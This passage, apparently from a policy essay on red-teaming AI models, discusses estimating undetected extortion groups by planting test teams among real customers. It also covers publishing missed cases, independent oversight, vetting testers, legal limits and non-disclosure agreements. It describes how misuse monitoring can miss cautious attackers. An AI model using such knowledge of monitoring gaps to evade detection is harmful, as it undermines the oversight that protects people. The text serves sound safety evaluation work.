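Somebody also has to look for the cases that the company missed, and the test can help. The 40 teams that used the guarded model left their conversations among the real ones. An outside auditor who doesn't know which conversations came from the test could search the records for extortion groups. If the auditor finds 12 of the 40 test teams and nine real groups, the detection rate is 30% and the estimated number of real groups is 9 / 0.3 = 30. With only 40 test teams, the true detection rate could be from about 18% to 45%, which puts the estimate between 20 and 50 groups. The true number could be higher, because real criminals may hide better than people who play them for a week.

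The company should publish the cases it missed as well as those it caught. Without explaining the attacker's method, it could report the kind of attacker, how long the case went unnoticed and whether the test had included anyone similar. If most misses involve attackers outside the chosen profile, the company needs new profiles. If they involve the same kind of group as the test did, the test probably had the wrong budget, task or testers.

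Companies have little incentive to do this alone. Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees who think their company wants to release a product may play down the risks. They suggest an independent body could oversee red-teaming, set rules on confidentiality and make sure findings become public where necessary. Such a body could also hold the forecasts, so that a company couldn't quietly drop those that proved wrong. The UK AI Security Institute encourages developers to publish their safety arguments with sensitive parts removed, and the same approach could work for a list of wrong forecasts.

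### Limits on pretending to be a criminal

NIST acknowledges that imitating an attacker realistically can be too dangerous or unethical, for instance if it means making a volatile substance or harming real people. A safer substitute task reduces the danger but may not remove it, because someone who learns to make a harmless organism with an AI model's help gains skills that also apply to making a harmful one. The organiser therefore has to vet the testers, which makes them less like the attackers they are imitating.

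The law limits what testers can do to get access. NIST recommends that companies waive their terms of service and legal liability for red teams. It also recommends that they publicly promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. But a company can give permission only for its own systems, so it can't authorise testers to buy stolen API keys, use another person's identity or attack a competitor's model. In the worked example, the organiser's price list replaces such purchases, and the prices would have to come from investigators who watch the real markets.

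External testers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Goldstein and Sastry want research on whether these discourage testers from speaking up when a company misrepresents its results. An agreement could protect the details of an attack while letting testers say whether the published summary is accurate.

When testers are hidden among real customers, reviewers may mistake them for a real extortion group and call the police. At least one person outside the review team needs a list of the test accounts and the authority to stop a referral. But testers with that protection know they won't go to prison. The organiser can fine a team whenever staff ban one of its accounts, but losing a few hundred dollars is a poor substitute for the fear of arrest. Testers will probably take more risks than a criminal who fears prison, and so get banned more often. The company should not assume that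 its monitoring would catch a cautious attacker as quickly.
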